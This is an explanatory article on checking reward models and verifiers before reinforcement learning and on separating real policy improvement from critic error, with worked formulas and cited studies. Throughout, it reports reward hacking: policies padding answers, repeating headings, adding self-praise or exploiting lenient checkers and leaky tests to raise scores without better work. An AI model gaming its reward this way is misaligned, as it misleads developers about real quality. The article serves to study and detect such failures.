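# Checking a Reward Model Before Reinforcement Learning, and Telling Policy Gains from Reward-Model Error

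## The training loop and the question of what improved

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it produces and making the high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model can predict text and follow instructions, to improve its mathematics, code or helpfulness. The model being trained is called the *policy* because, given a prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. A separate program, the *critic*, scores those outputs. The critic can be a neural network fitted to human preferences, a few lines of code that check an answer, or another language model with grading instructions.

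Whatever its form, the critic is a stand-in for the quality the designers want, and it makes mistakes. When the score rises, the policy may have become better at its task, or it may have found outputs that the critic overrates, a problem researchers call reward hacking or over-optimisation. The score alone doesn't show which has happened, so developers need to know what errors the critic makes, preferably before they train on it, and they need some measurement of the trained policy that doesn't come from the critic.

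### One training step

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer questions about scientific and technical documents. At each step, the policy writes 32 answers to each of 64 questions, 2,048 in all, sampling at random so that the answers differ. The critic, a language model whose weights stay fixed, then grades every answer. It receives the question, the answer, the passage the question came from and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria, and it awards points on each criterion. The reward is the points awarded divided by the maximum, which gives a number between 0 and 1. The policy receives only the question, so it can't copy from the passage. The optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable, and the updated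 policy writes the answers for the next step.

The optimiser in this run is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each output with the others for the same prompt:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a problem, and the critic gives two of them a 1 and the rest a 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. The update makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, whether or not the accepted answers were right. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that when all the answers to a prompt receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes almost nothing to the update.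 This holds however many of the answers are wrong. Clipping removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set amount in one update, about 20% in the run by Bhattarai and colleagues.

Many training objectives also carry a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the penalty subtracts from the reward as the policy drifts away from a frozen copy of its starting point:

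maximise: average score − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. It was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.01 for Bhattarai and colleagues. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that without the penalty, a policy may move far from where it began and exploit weaknesses of an imperfect reward model. The penalty is imprecise because it applies to all drift, whether the drift leads to better answers or only to answers that score higher. According to Lambert's (2025) textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many developers now switch it off entirely when training reasoning models.

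### The kinds of critic

Critics differ mainly in what they compare an output with.

- A preference reward model turns a prompt and an output into a single number. Developers fit it to pairs of outputs in which somebody preferred one, so that the probability of preferring A to B is σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is the logistic function. Only differences carry meaning here: adding ten to every score would fit the data equally well.
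- A rule checker extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer, by matching text, by numerical tolerance or by symbolic algebra. The crudest version rejects "0.5" when the reference is "1/2".
- Unit tests run a program that the policy wrote and check what it returns on chosen inputs.
- An LLM judge with a reference answer is a language model that reads the output beside the answer key and decides whether they agree. It can cope with phrasings that defeat a rule.
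- A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, where the other kinds mostly score the finished result.
- A rubric judge is a language model that grades against a list of criteria and gives partial credit. Developers also use such judges on the record of an agent's run, meaning a long series of actions with tools.

A critic that only accepts or rejects is called a *verifier*. Rule checkers and unit tests usually work this way, and so do many reference-answer judges.

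The word "critic" has an older meaning in reinforcement learning that is easy to confuse with the one used here. Actor-critic algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation, which GRPO simplifies) train a second network, often called the critic, alongside the policy to predict from a partly written output how much reward is still to come. Comparing the actual score with the expected one makes the updates less noisy. From here on, *value function* means this second network, and "critic" means only the scorer that supplies the reward. The value function learns from the scorer's numbers, so it can't correct them. If the scorer overrates empty answers, a perfect value function will predict high scores for them. GRPO uses the group mean instead of a value function.

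### True reward, proxy gain and true gain

The *true reward* is the quality that the designers want. For most tasks nobody can observe it directly, so they rely on a *reference measurement*, the best substitute they can get, such as careful human labels, an exact check, or a panel of independent judges. It has to stay out of training, because the policy will optimise anything that supplies reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reference is a large vision-language model that the researchers call only at evaluation time. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained policies on the verdicts of LLM judges while a hidden rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct. The checker agreed with a blind hand audit on 195 of 200 responses.

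The *proxy gain* is the rise in the critic's average score between the starting policy and the trained one. The *true gain* is the rise in true reward between the same two policies, as estimated by the reference measurement.

Two rates describe a verifier's errors. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of good outputs it accepts, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of bad outputs it accepts. A verifier that accepts 95 of 100 correct answers and 10 of 100 wrong ones has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish withholding reward from good outputs from rewarding bad ones, and these errors affect training differently.

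Measuring such rates takes *held-out data*, which for a critic means labelled outputs that were not used to fit or tune it. Without such data, a critic can appear more accurate than it is. The developers in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tuned a judge's prompt on a subset of 15 directories until the judge exactly matched the human labels 80% of the time. On the full suite of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched them 51.9% of the time.

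*On-policy outputs* are samples from the policy being trained, rather than a fixed collection from other models. They matter because the policy keeps changing, so a reward model that graded the early outputs accurately may later have to grade outputs unlike any it was tested on. *DeepSeekMath* addresses this in its iterative version of GRPO by repeatedly retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10% of older data.

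### The attribution problem

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true reward + bias + noise

Over many outputs the noise averages out, so the proxy gain is the true gain plus the change in average bias. The training curve shows only the total.

To see the parts separately, the researchers deliberately added a bias to the reward. They trained the policy, a small model, on a judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise in the answer. In six of eight settings the policy learned to produce the feature, and the rewarded score kept rising while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the starting model scored 42.8. Training without a bonus raised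 this to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1, even though the rewarded score rose steadily during that run. The researchers could detect the decline because they knew which bias they had added. A real critic's biases are unknown and hard to separate. The ordinary score also came from an LLM judge, so it surely had some biases too.

Natural errors can produce the same gap. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment by Zhang in which leaky unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points while accuracy on held-out problems changed by 0.20.

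### Why fresh prompts don't settle it

Researchers usually check a trained model on prompts left out of training. Bhattarai and colleagues set aside 15% of their roughly 100,000 questions as a test set and graded the answers with the same judge that had supplied the training reward. The starting model scored 26.1% of the available points, a version fine-tuned on example answers scored 41.8%, and the policy after GRPO scored 71.7%. During the run, the reward on validation questions also kept pace with the reward on training questions.

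That is good evidence that the policy learned more than just the training questions, but it has no bearing on whether the judge's scores were accurate. Lambert's textbook distinguishes two failures that people often confuse. In overfitting, a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. In over-optimisation, the model's scores improve on new prompts as well as old, but the higher scores no longer reflect progress toward the goal. Fresh prompts can expose overfitting, but they are nearly useless for detecting over-optimisation if the same judge does the scoring.

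Each criterion in these rubrics comes with a list of expected keywords, and the judge might, for example, give points to answers that pile up plausible technical terms. This example is hypothetical, and nobody has shown that it occurred. A policy that learned to pile up such terms would do so on every new question, and its held-out score would rise much as it would if the policy had learned the science.

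Bhattarai and colleagues use held-out reward from the same judge interface as their main check. They write that they have no independent measurements of human agreement or of reliability across judges, and they acknowledge that held-out reward doesn't by itself rule out hacking specific to their judge.

Four benchmarks that score answers by matching them to a key provide some outside evidence. The trained policy rose from 84.53% to 85.44% on GSM8K and from 50.06% to 52.88% on MATH, both sets of mathematics problems. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it rose from 25.22% to 33.93%, and on that benchmark's "Diamond" subset from 24.24% to 32.32%. The policy probably did improve in some way that doesn't depend on the judge. But the average rise is about 5 points, against 45.6 on the rubric, and it comes from different tasks and a single run without confidence intervals. GPQA questions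 also have four options, so the starting model did no better than guessing, and some of the improvement there could come from answering in the expected format. We can't tell from these results how much of the 45.6-point gain is real.

### The case for testing the critic first

Developers could skip the test, train the policy and evaluate the critic by the result. One objection is the amount of compute this takes. Lambert puts a single experimental run in research on scaling up reinforcement learning at 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model, took 147,000. Testing the critic requires no training. Grading 2,000 labelled outputs would take about as many calls to the judge as one step of the run that Bhattarai and colleagues describe. The labels also cost money, and for expert tasks they may be most of the cost.

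The result is also hard to interpret. A bad final policy may come from a bad reward or from an optimiser that failed to make use of a good one, and Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, point out that you can't tell which from the policy's performance. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, raise the same complaint about reinforcement learning in general. In an experiment by El Mansouri that Gupta and Joshi summarise, random flips of the reward lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Part of that drop may have come from an unstable optimiser rather than from critic error, because the training set-up had left out clipping, and a short additional experiment that restored it raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points.

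A good final score is also ambiguous. If a verifier accepts 70% of a policy's answers, the policy may be right 70% of the time, or it may be right much less often and the verifier may be lenient. It is impossible to tell which without an estimate of the verifier's error rates, and this is true of every score during training.

A test on labelled data still does not reliably predict how training will go. Wen and colleagues found only a weak positive link between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. A test can be more informative when it covers the policy as well as the reward model. Lyu and colleagues audited both a judge and a small policy before training and could predict which of the judge's flaws the policy would exploit first, though they had already primed the policy to produce the flawed outputs.

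## How critic error turns into apparent improvement

The easiest critic to analyse is a verifier, because it only accepts or rejects and its errors come down to two rates. Let c be the share of the policy's outputs that are correct. The verifier accepts correct outputs at its true-positive rate and wrong ones at its false-positive rate, so the share it accepts overall is:

acceptance = TPR × c + FPR × (1 − c)

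Epidemiologists use the same equation to relate the share of people who test positive to the share who are ill, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains. In reinforcement learning, the policy maximises only acceptance. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses an idealised version of training in which average acceptance can never fall. Even there, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong may grow, and acceptance may drop on particular prompts.

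### Splitting a rise in acceptance

Acceptance can rise because c rises, because TPR rises or because FPR rises. To separate these, use the fact that when a product x × y changes, the change is exactly (mean x) × Δy + (mean y) × Δx, where Δ means end value minus start value and each mean is the average of the start and end values. Apply this to both products in the equation and collect the terms in Δc:

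change in acceptance = (mean J) × Δc + (mean c) × ΔTPR + (1 − mean c) × ΔFPR

Here J is the Youden index, TPR − FPR. Suppose that during training the share of correct outputs rises from 0.40 to 0.50, TPR from 0.90 to 0.95, and FPR from 0.10 to 0.30. The acceptance rate then rises from 0.42 to 0.625, a proxy gain of 0.205.

| Part of the gain | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 0.725 × 0.10 | 0.0725 |
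| Correct answers put in a form the verifier accepts | 0.45 × 0.05 | 0.0225 |
| More wrong answers accepted | 0.55 × 0.20 | 0.11 |

Only about a third of the gain is real improvement, and more than half comes from wrong answers that the verifier now accepts. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 14% to 24%. The row about form covers cases such as a policy learning to write "1/2" instead of "0.5" because the verifier recognises only the fraction. That change is progress only if someone needs the answer as a fraction.

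The parts of the split add up exactly to the total, but using averages is a convention. Real improvement would be 0.08 if J were held at its starting value and 0.065 if J were held at its final value.

A frozen verifier's error rates still change because they are averages over whatever the policy writes. If the verifier wrongly accepts any answer that lists several candidates, and 10% of the policy's wrong answers do that, its false positive rate is 10%. Once the policy lists several candidates in every wrong answer, the same verifier has a false positive rate of 100%.

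If the rates stay constant, the last two parts are zero and the change in acceptance is J × Δc. At a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10, the same real improvement would take acceptance from 0.42 to 0.50, a rise of 0.08 for a true gain of 0.10. Constant errors shift the acceptance rate and shrink the measured gain, but as long as J is positive, acceptance rises only when correctness does. J also scales the training signal, so it affects how fast the policy learns.

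This is why Gupta and Joshi separate random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if, once we know whether the output is correct, nothing else about the prompt or the output makes the error more or less likely. A policy can't learn to trigger such errors, so the error rates don't change as it trains. Systematic errors depend on some property of the output, such as its format or a keyword, which the policy can learn to produce.

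A verifier's error rates can change a lot during training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested verifiers that wrongly accepted numerical answers within some distance of the right one, and training drove the false positive rate close to 1. When the range of wrongly accepted answers was halved and put entirely on one side of the right answer, the false positive rate again went close to 1, and the trained policies were worse than before, apparently because the lopsided reward taught them to overestimate or underestimate. Measuring the error rate before training would not have predicted either result.

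Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with an LLM judge marking each rubric criterion as met or unmet. Every 25 training iterations, they measured what fraction of the judge's newly credited criteria a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected. With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, this fraction grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. These fractions are shares of new credit rather than false-positive rates, but they show that the weak judge's additional rewards came increasingly from its mistakes as training went on.

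All of this depends on what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designers want valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive, so the same run would have a lower c and a higher FPR. The reference measurement can also be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes the experiment from the previous section in which leaky unit tests inflated the training reward. False positives made up 8.82% of the programs that the leaky tests rewarded. But when the researchers audited all 2,821 such cases in one part of the experiment, they confirmed only 48% as wrong code, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. They also checked for other causes, including timeouts and defective tests in the stricter suite.

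### Selection on a noisy score

Reward models and rubric judges give grades, so there are no acceptance rates to split. The simplest model of a graded critic is:

score = true reward + error

If a critic's error is independent of the true reward, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, the critic ranks two outputs correctly 75% of the time. A point whose coordinates are the outputs' difference in true reward and their difference in error is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The critic gets the order wrong only when the error difference has the opposite sign to the reward difference and is larger in magnitude. This happens in two 45-degree wedges, which together make up a quarter of the circle.

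Suppose a score is the sum of true reward and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Measured in standard deviations of true reward, the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. If the policy writes 16 outputs and we keep the one with the highest score, that score is on average 1.77 of its own standard deviations above the mean, or about 2.50. The chosen output's true reward is only about 1.25 above average, because error accounts for half of the higher score on average. Errors average zero over all outputs, but choosing the highest score favors outputs with positive errors.

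Suppose a second critic, just as noisy as the first but with independent errors, scored the chosen outputs. On average, its scores would be 1.25 higher than usual, which is the true gain. The second critic can measure this gain without being more accurate than the first, as long as their errors are independent.

With unequal variances, the real share of the gain is Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error)), a result that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive. We can also write it in terms of ranking accuracy p:

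real share = sin²(180° × (p − 0.5))

When the reward model is 90% accurate, about 90% of the apparent gain is real. That share falls to half at 75% accuracy and to less than a tenth at 60%. These figures apply to pairs of outputs drawn at random from the same policy for the same prompt. A test set of easy pairs would give a higher accuracy and so overstate the share of the gain that is real.

In this model, true reward always rises with the score, though more slowly. But in many training runs, true reward peaks and then falls, so at least one of the model's assumptions must fail in practice.

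### Heavy tails, and errors that share a cause

One suspect is the normal distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when a critic's error is heavy-tailed and true reward is not, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score, almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, and no more true reward than the starting policy. (The name refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.)

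Suppose an error larger than t has probability 1/t³, so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average score by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of roughly 0.15 from the original policy. A policy that produces errors above 100,000 needs them only once in 10,000 outputs for the same rise, and its KL divergence is about 0.002. The policy therefore has to change less when the errors it exploits are more extreme. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, errors above 1,000 would be so rare that producing them 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

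The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. The result reverses when error and true reward are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit. In that case, the true reward of the best policy grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. With the larger model, they also scored 16,000 texts that a chat model had written. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model but gain less than 0.03 in average reward, which is a very poor exploit. The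 search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. Still, heavy tails probably don't explain the declines that researchers saw with reward models of this kind. Policies also exploit verifiers and rubric judges, whose scores can't be heavy-tailed because they have fixed limits.

The independence assumption is more likely to be at fault. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with answer length. If longer answers were usually better in the data that trained a reward model, it may learn that longer is always better. Its error then becomes a bonus for every long answer on every prompt, rather than a separate draw for each output, and a policy can get that bonus just by writing longer answers. Suppose some padding adds 0.3 to the reward model's error and lowers the true reward by 0.1. The score rises by 0.2 although the answer is worse,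 which can't happen on average in the independent model. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

Errors can also depend on quality without favouring any style. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, a critic's errors average zero at every level of quality but are large for middling outputs and absent for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then go to middling outputs with large positive errors, so true reward levels off however strongly outputs are selected for their scores. This critic would pass a test that checked only for average bias.

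### Over-optimisation in experiments

Gao and colleagues systematically measured the rise and fall of true reward in 2022. Human labels would have cost too much for so many measurements, so they replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n selection, where the policy writes n outputs and the proxy picks one. Because the gold model could score any output without human labelling, they could track both the proxy score and the gold score throughout optimisation.

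The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α determines how steep the early rise is, and β determines how quickly the critic's errors outweigh it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested it at n = 60,000, where it held. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, because it implies an infinite slope there.

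Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score the policy reached at a given KL divergence, and its effect was much like stopping the run earlier. The researchers attribute the decline in gold score mostly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. Kwa and colleagues hold a compatible view. Because the reward models they tested look light-tailed, they think dependence between error and true reward explains the decline.

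The gold model is a neural network of the same family as the proxies, and the experiment doesn't measure any difference between its preferences and those of people. The curves show what happens when a policy optimises an imperfect copy of a known target, but they don't show when the peak would come for another critic.

Two studies from 2026 found the same pattern with LLM judges. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one from another company both graded the policy's answers to 1,000 different medical prompts. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, too much to use for every answer in training. The scores it gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's scores climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points.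 On science questions, the stronger judge's scores fell much more steeply, from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

Yang and colleagues argue that harshness alone cannot explain why the stronger judge's scores fell while the training judge's rose, because a fixed bias would only move the stronger judge's whole curve up or down. The three-part split supports the slightly stronger claim that a reference judge with constant error rates on each criterion and a positive J would show a fall only if quality had fallen. Yang and colleagues concede that the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the policy changed, but two observations make that less likely. The training judge's disagreements with the stronger judge were almost all in one direction, with at most 3.1% of criteria wrongly denied. The late answers also consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which meet criteria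 about structure without adding much content. On science, every late answer ran into the length limit.

Their remedy is to drop a random 30–50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, using the same subset for all answers to a prompt, so that a trick aimed at one criterion doesn't raise the reward every time. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's score from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. The peaks hardly changed, and the science score fell by 16 points after its peak rather than 21.5, so the policy still over-optimised, but more slowly. These results come from one run per condition.

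*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studies creative writing, with language models as critics that choose between two stories. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on Reddit votes to serve as the reference judge, then trained smaller judges on its choices. Some of the small judges answered immediately, and others reasoned first. At each training step, the policy wrote two stories per prompt, a small judge picked one, and the update made the policy more likely to write stories like it. The reference judge rated the policies during training with Elo scores.

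At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge on a fixed set of human-written stories more often than the immediate-answer judges did. Yet the immediate-answer judges produced policies with a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. After their peaks, policies trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points by the end of the run, compared with 60 for policies trained by immediate-answer judges. In one comparison, a 4-billion-parameter policy fell from 803 to 501 under a reasoning judge of the same size. An earlier checkpoint of a reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, was also a better source of reward than a later one with 82.3%.

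These results don't show that reasoning makes judges easier to exploit, because the two kinds of judge also had different training methods. The reference judge was an immediate-answer model of the same family, so it may have shared some preferences with the judges that did better. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the best policies and chose the immediate-answer side in 42, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the top-rated stories from a policy trained by an immediate-answer judge began with the same line. The reference judge rated these stories highly, but few readers would want to read many stories with the same opening.

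The effect of policy size is unsettled. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. With reasoning judges, Raychev and colleagues found that the largest policy peaked much earlier than the next largest, around step 130 compared with step 320. These results may not conflict, because steps and KL divergence measure different things, but a stopping point that is safe for one policy may be too late for another.

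### The proxy gap and its change

The distance between the two curves in these experiments has a standard definition. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the signed proxy gap of a policy as:

gap = average proxy score − average true reward

The trained policy's gap minus the starting policy's gap equals the proxy gain minus the true gain. This change is more informative than the gap itself, which includes errors that existed before training and may be harmless. For example, a critic that scores every output 10 points too high has a gap of 10, but it ranks outputs perfectly, and a policy trained on it learns what it would have learned from true reward. The level of the gap is meaningless for preference reward models, because their zero point is arbitrary. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged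 zero, which means the gaps in their plots are changes since the start of training.

A small gap at the start doesn't prove that the critic is accurate, either. In the worked example above, the gap before training is only 0.42 − 0.40 = 0.02 because the verifier wrongly rejects 4% of all outputs and wrongly accepts 6%, and these errors nearly cancel. By the end of training, the gap has grown by 0.105 to 0.125. The changing error rates added 0.1325 to acceptance, but this was partly offset because the verifier failed to register 0.0275 of the real improvement.

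The change has its own weakness because it requires both measurements to share a scale. If a critic's score rises two points for every point of true quality, the gap widens whenever the policy improves, even without exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues avoid this by giving the training judge and the reference panel the same prompts, answers, rubrics and scoring formula, so that any gap comes from the judging. Wahi also recommends reporting both averages alongside the gap, since true reward can rise, plateau or fall while the gap widens. In a production system that Wahi describes, an automatic prompt revision raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

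### Overestimation in value functions

The best-of-16 problem also arises in value functions, even when the reward is exact. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm, estimates how much future reward each action will bring. To update an estimate, it uses the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) explains that the algorithm uses the same estimates to select an action and to evaluate it, so it tends to select actions whose values are overestimated. The paper proves that if m actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero with a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1, that is at least a third of a point, and typically more. Later updates use the inflated estimate and pass the error back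 to earlier states.

Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, choosing the action with one and evaluating it with the other. The second set acts as the second critic did in the selection example, and it helps for the same reason. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested a version of the method on Atari games by comparing the estimated values with the rewards the trained agents then collected. The ordinary algorithm's estimates were consistently well above the actual returns by the end of training. In two games where the estimates were extremely inflated, the agent's score dropped when the overestimation began. The double version's estimates were much closer to the returns, and it learned better policies in several games. As with the proxy gap, a uniform overestimate would have been harmless because it doesn't change the order of the actions.

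The estimates used to evaluate actions have to be properly separate from those used to choose them. The Atari version evaluated actions with an older copy of the same network, which *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes as only a partial remedy. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) found that this approach offered little improvement in actor-critic algorithms, where the policy changes slowly and the old copy is almost identical to the new one. They proved that, under some basic assumptions, these algorithms also overestimate, although no step explicitly takes a maximum. In simulated walking and hopping tasks, they compared the average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return over 1,000 episodes and found that the estimate was clearly higher. Their algorithm, TD3, trains two value functions and uses the lower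 estimate. This can underestimate values, but the policy avoids actions with low estimates, so those errors tend not to spread.

Comparing a value function's estimates with observed returns is a sound way to check the value function, and it takes little compute. But it doesn't show whether the critic's scores are correct, because the returns consist of those same scores.

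## Building a labelled test set and reading its results

A labelled test set is a collection of outputs, each judged by both the critic and a more trustworthy labeller. Comparing their verdicts gives the critic's error rates on those outputs, so the choice of outputs matters as much as the quality of the labels.

### Choosing the outputs

The best source of outputs for the test set is the policy that the developers are about to train, answering its own training prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the reward model scores only outputs of this kind during training. Its accuracy on a public benchmark such as RewardBench 2, which uses other prompts and other models' outputs, can therefore be misleading.

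*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes an audit of real outputs. The policy had to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written a separate checking program for each statement. After abandoning a hand-written suite of test cases for these programs, the researchers sampled 177 answers from their models, 101 accepted and 76 rejected, and one researcher judged each answer. They traced no case to a faulty checking program.

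Sampling accepted and rejected outputs separately is sensible when one group is rare, but the raw counts then give the wrong error rates. Suppose a verifier accepts 18% of all outputs. Labellers check 100 accepted outputs and find 50 correct, then check 100 rejected ones and find 1 correct. The raw counts give a false-positive rate of 50/149, or 34%. Weighting each group by its share of all outputs gives about 10%, because most wrong outputs are among the 82% that the verifier rejects.

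The set also needs enough hard prompts, because errors often cluster in them. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and only 0.6% in the easiest. Hard prompts produce few correct answers, so a small random sample may include almost no correct answers to them. Developers can oversample hard prompts if they report them separately or reweight the results to match the training mix. They should also take several outputs per prompt to test how the critic ranks answers to the same question.

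### Labelling without the critic's verdict

Labellers should not see the critic's verdict before labelling an answer, because a plausible verdict is easy to accept. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 as a reference judge for medical rubrics and asked two experts to review 50 of its verdicts. Neither expert found an error, but reviewing a finished verdict is a weaker check than labelling the answer from scratch and comparing afterwards.

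At least some outputs need two labellers working separately, to show how well defined the task is. Raw agreement overstates this, because two people who both mark most answers wrong will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Plesner and colleagues compared three reference judges on 454 rubric criteria, and each judge marked about 40% of the criteria as met. Two judges who each marked 40% at random would agree on 52% of the criteria (0.4² + 0.6²). GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 84.4%, which gives a kappa of 0.67.

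Perfect agreement between labellers can be a sign that their labels weren't independent. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) had 5,556 mathematical answers labelled by hand. Two people labelled the same 200 and agreed on every one, although some required judging whether two expressions were equivalent. Xin calls this atypical and says the labellers may have shared conventions or worked in sessions that weren't separate enough. Xin suggests a larger, blinded repeat, with a rule for settling disagreements fixed in advance.

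For answer checkers, the labels can be constructed. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an earlier audit by Xin, rewrites reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, and in other ways that do. If the checker rejects a rewrite that keeps the meaning, that is certainly a false negative, and if it accepts one that changes the meaning, that is certainly a false positive. The method produced 307,420 verdicts without human labelling. It can find defects in a checker, but the error rates it measures apply to the rewrites, and a policy may write its answers quite differently.

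### Keeping the set separate and the critic fixed

Held-out labels must not influence any decision about the critic, including choosing a threshold, editing the judge's prompt or picking the best of several critics. *Audit-First VAPO* (2026) describes a strict procedure for a mathematics verifier. The researchers fit thresholds on a calibration split, freeze them, train the policy on another split and keep the test split sealed. They attach the held-out and test labels only after the system has recorded its decisions.

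It is easy to use the same labels both to choose a checker and to score it, as Xin's study did. For each answer format, Xin picked whichever of five checkers agreed best with the human labels, then scored the combination on the same labels. The combination reached 97.1%, but Xin describes this result as in-sample and says it needs to be repeated on held-out data.

That figure also covers only 55.6% of the outputs. Every accuracy figure should come with its coverage, the share of outputs on which the critic gives a usable verdict. In the same study, exact text matching was 75.9% accurate on all outputs, while a numerical checker was 98.2% accurate on the 30.9% it could handle. In an extreme case from Plesner and colleagues' screening of 52 candidate judges, one model agreed with the reference labels 100% of the time, but it had failed to answer on 99.1% of the criteria, and its score came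 from a single criterion. For training, a missing verdict should count as whatever reward the training code would assign, which is often zero.

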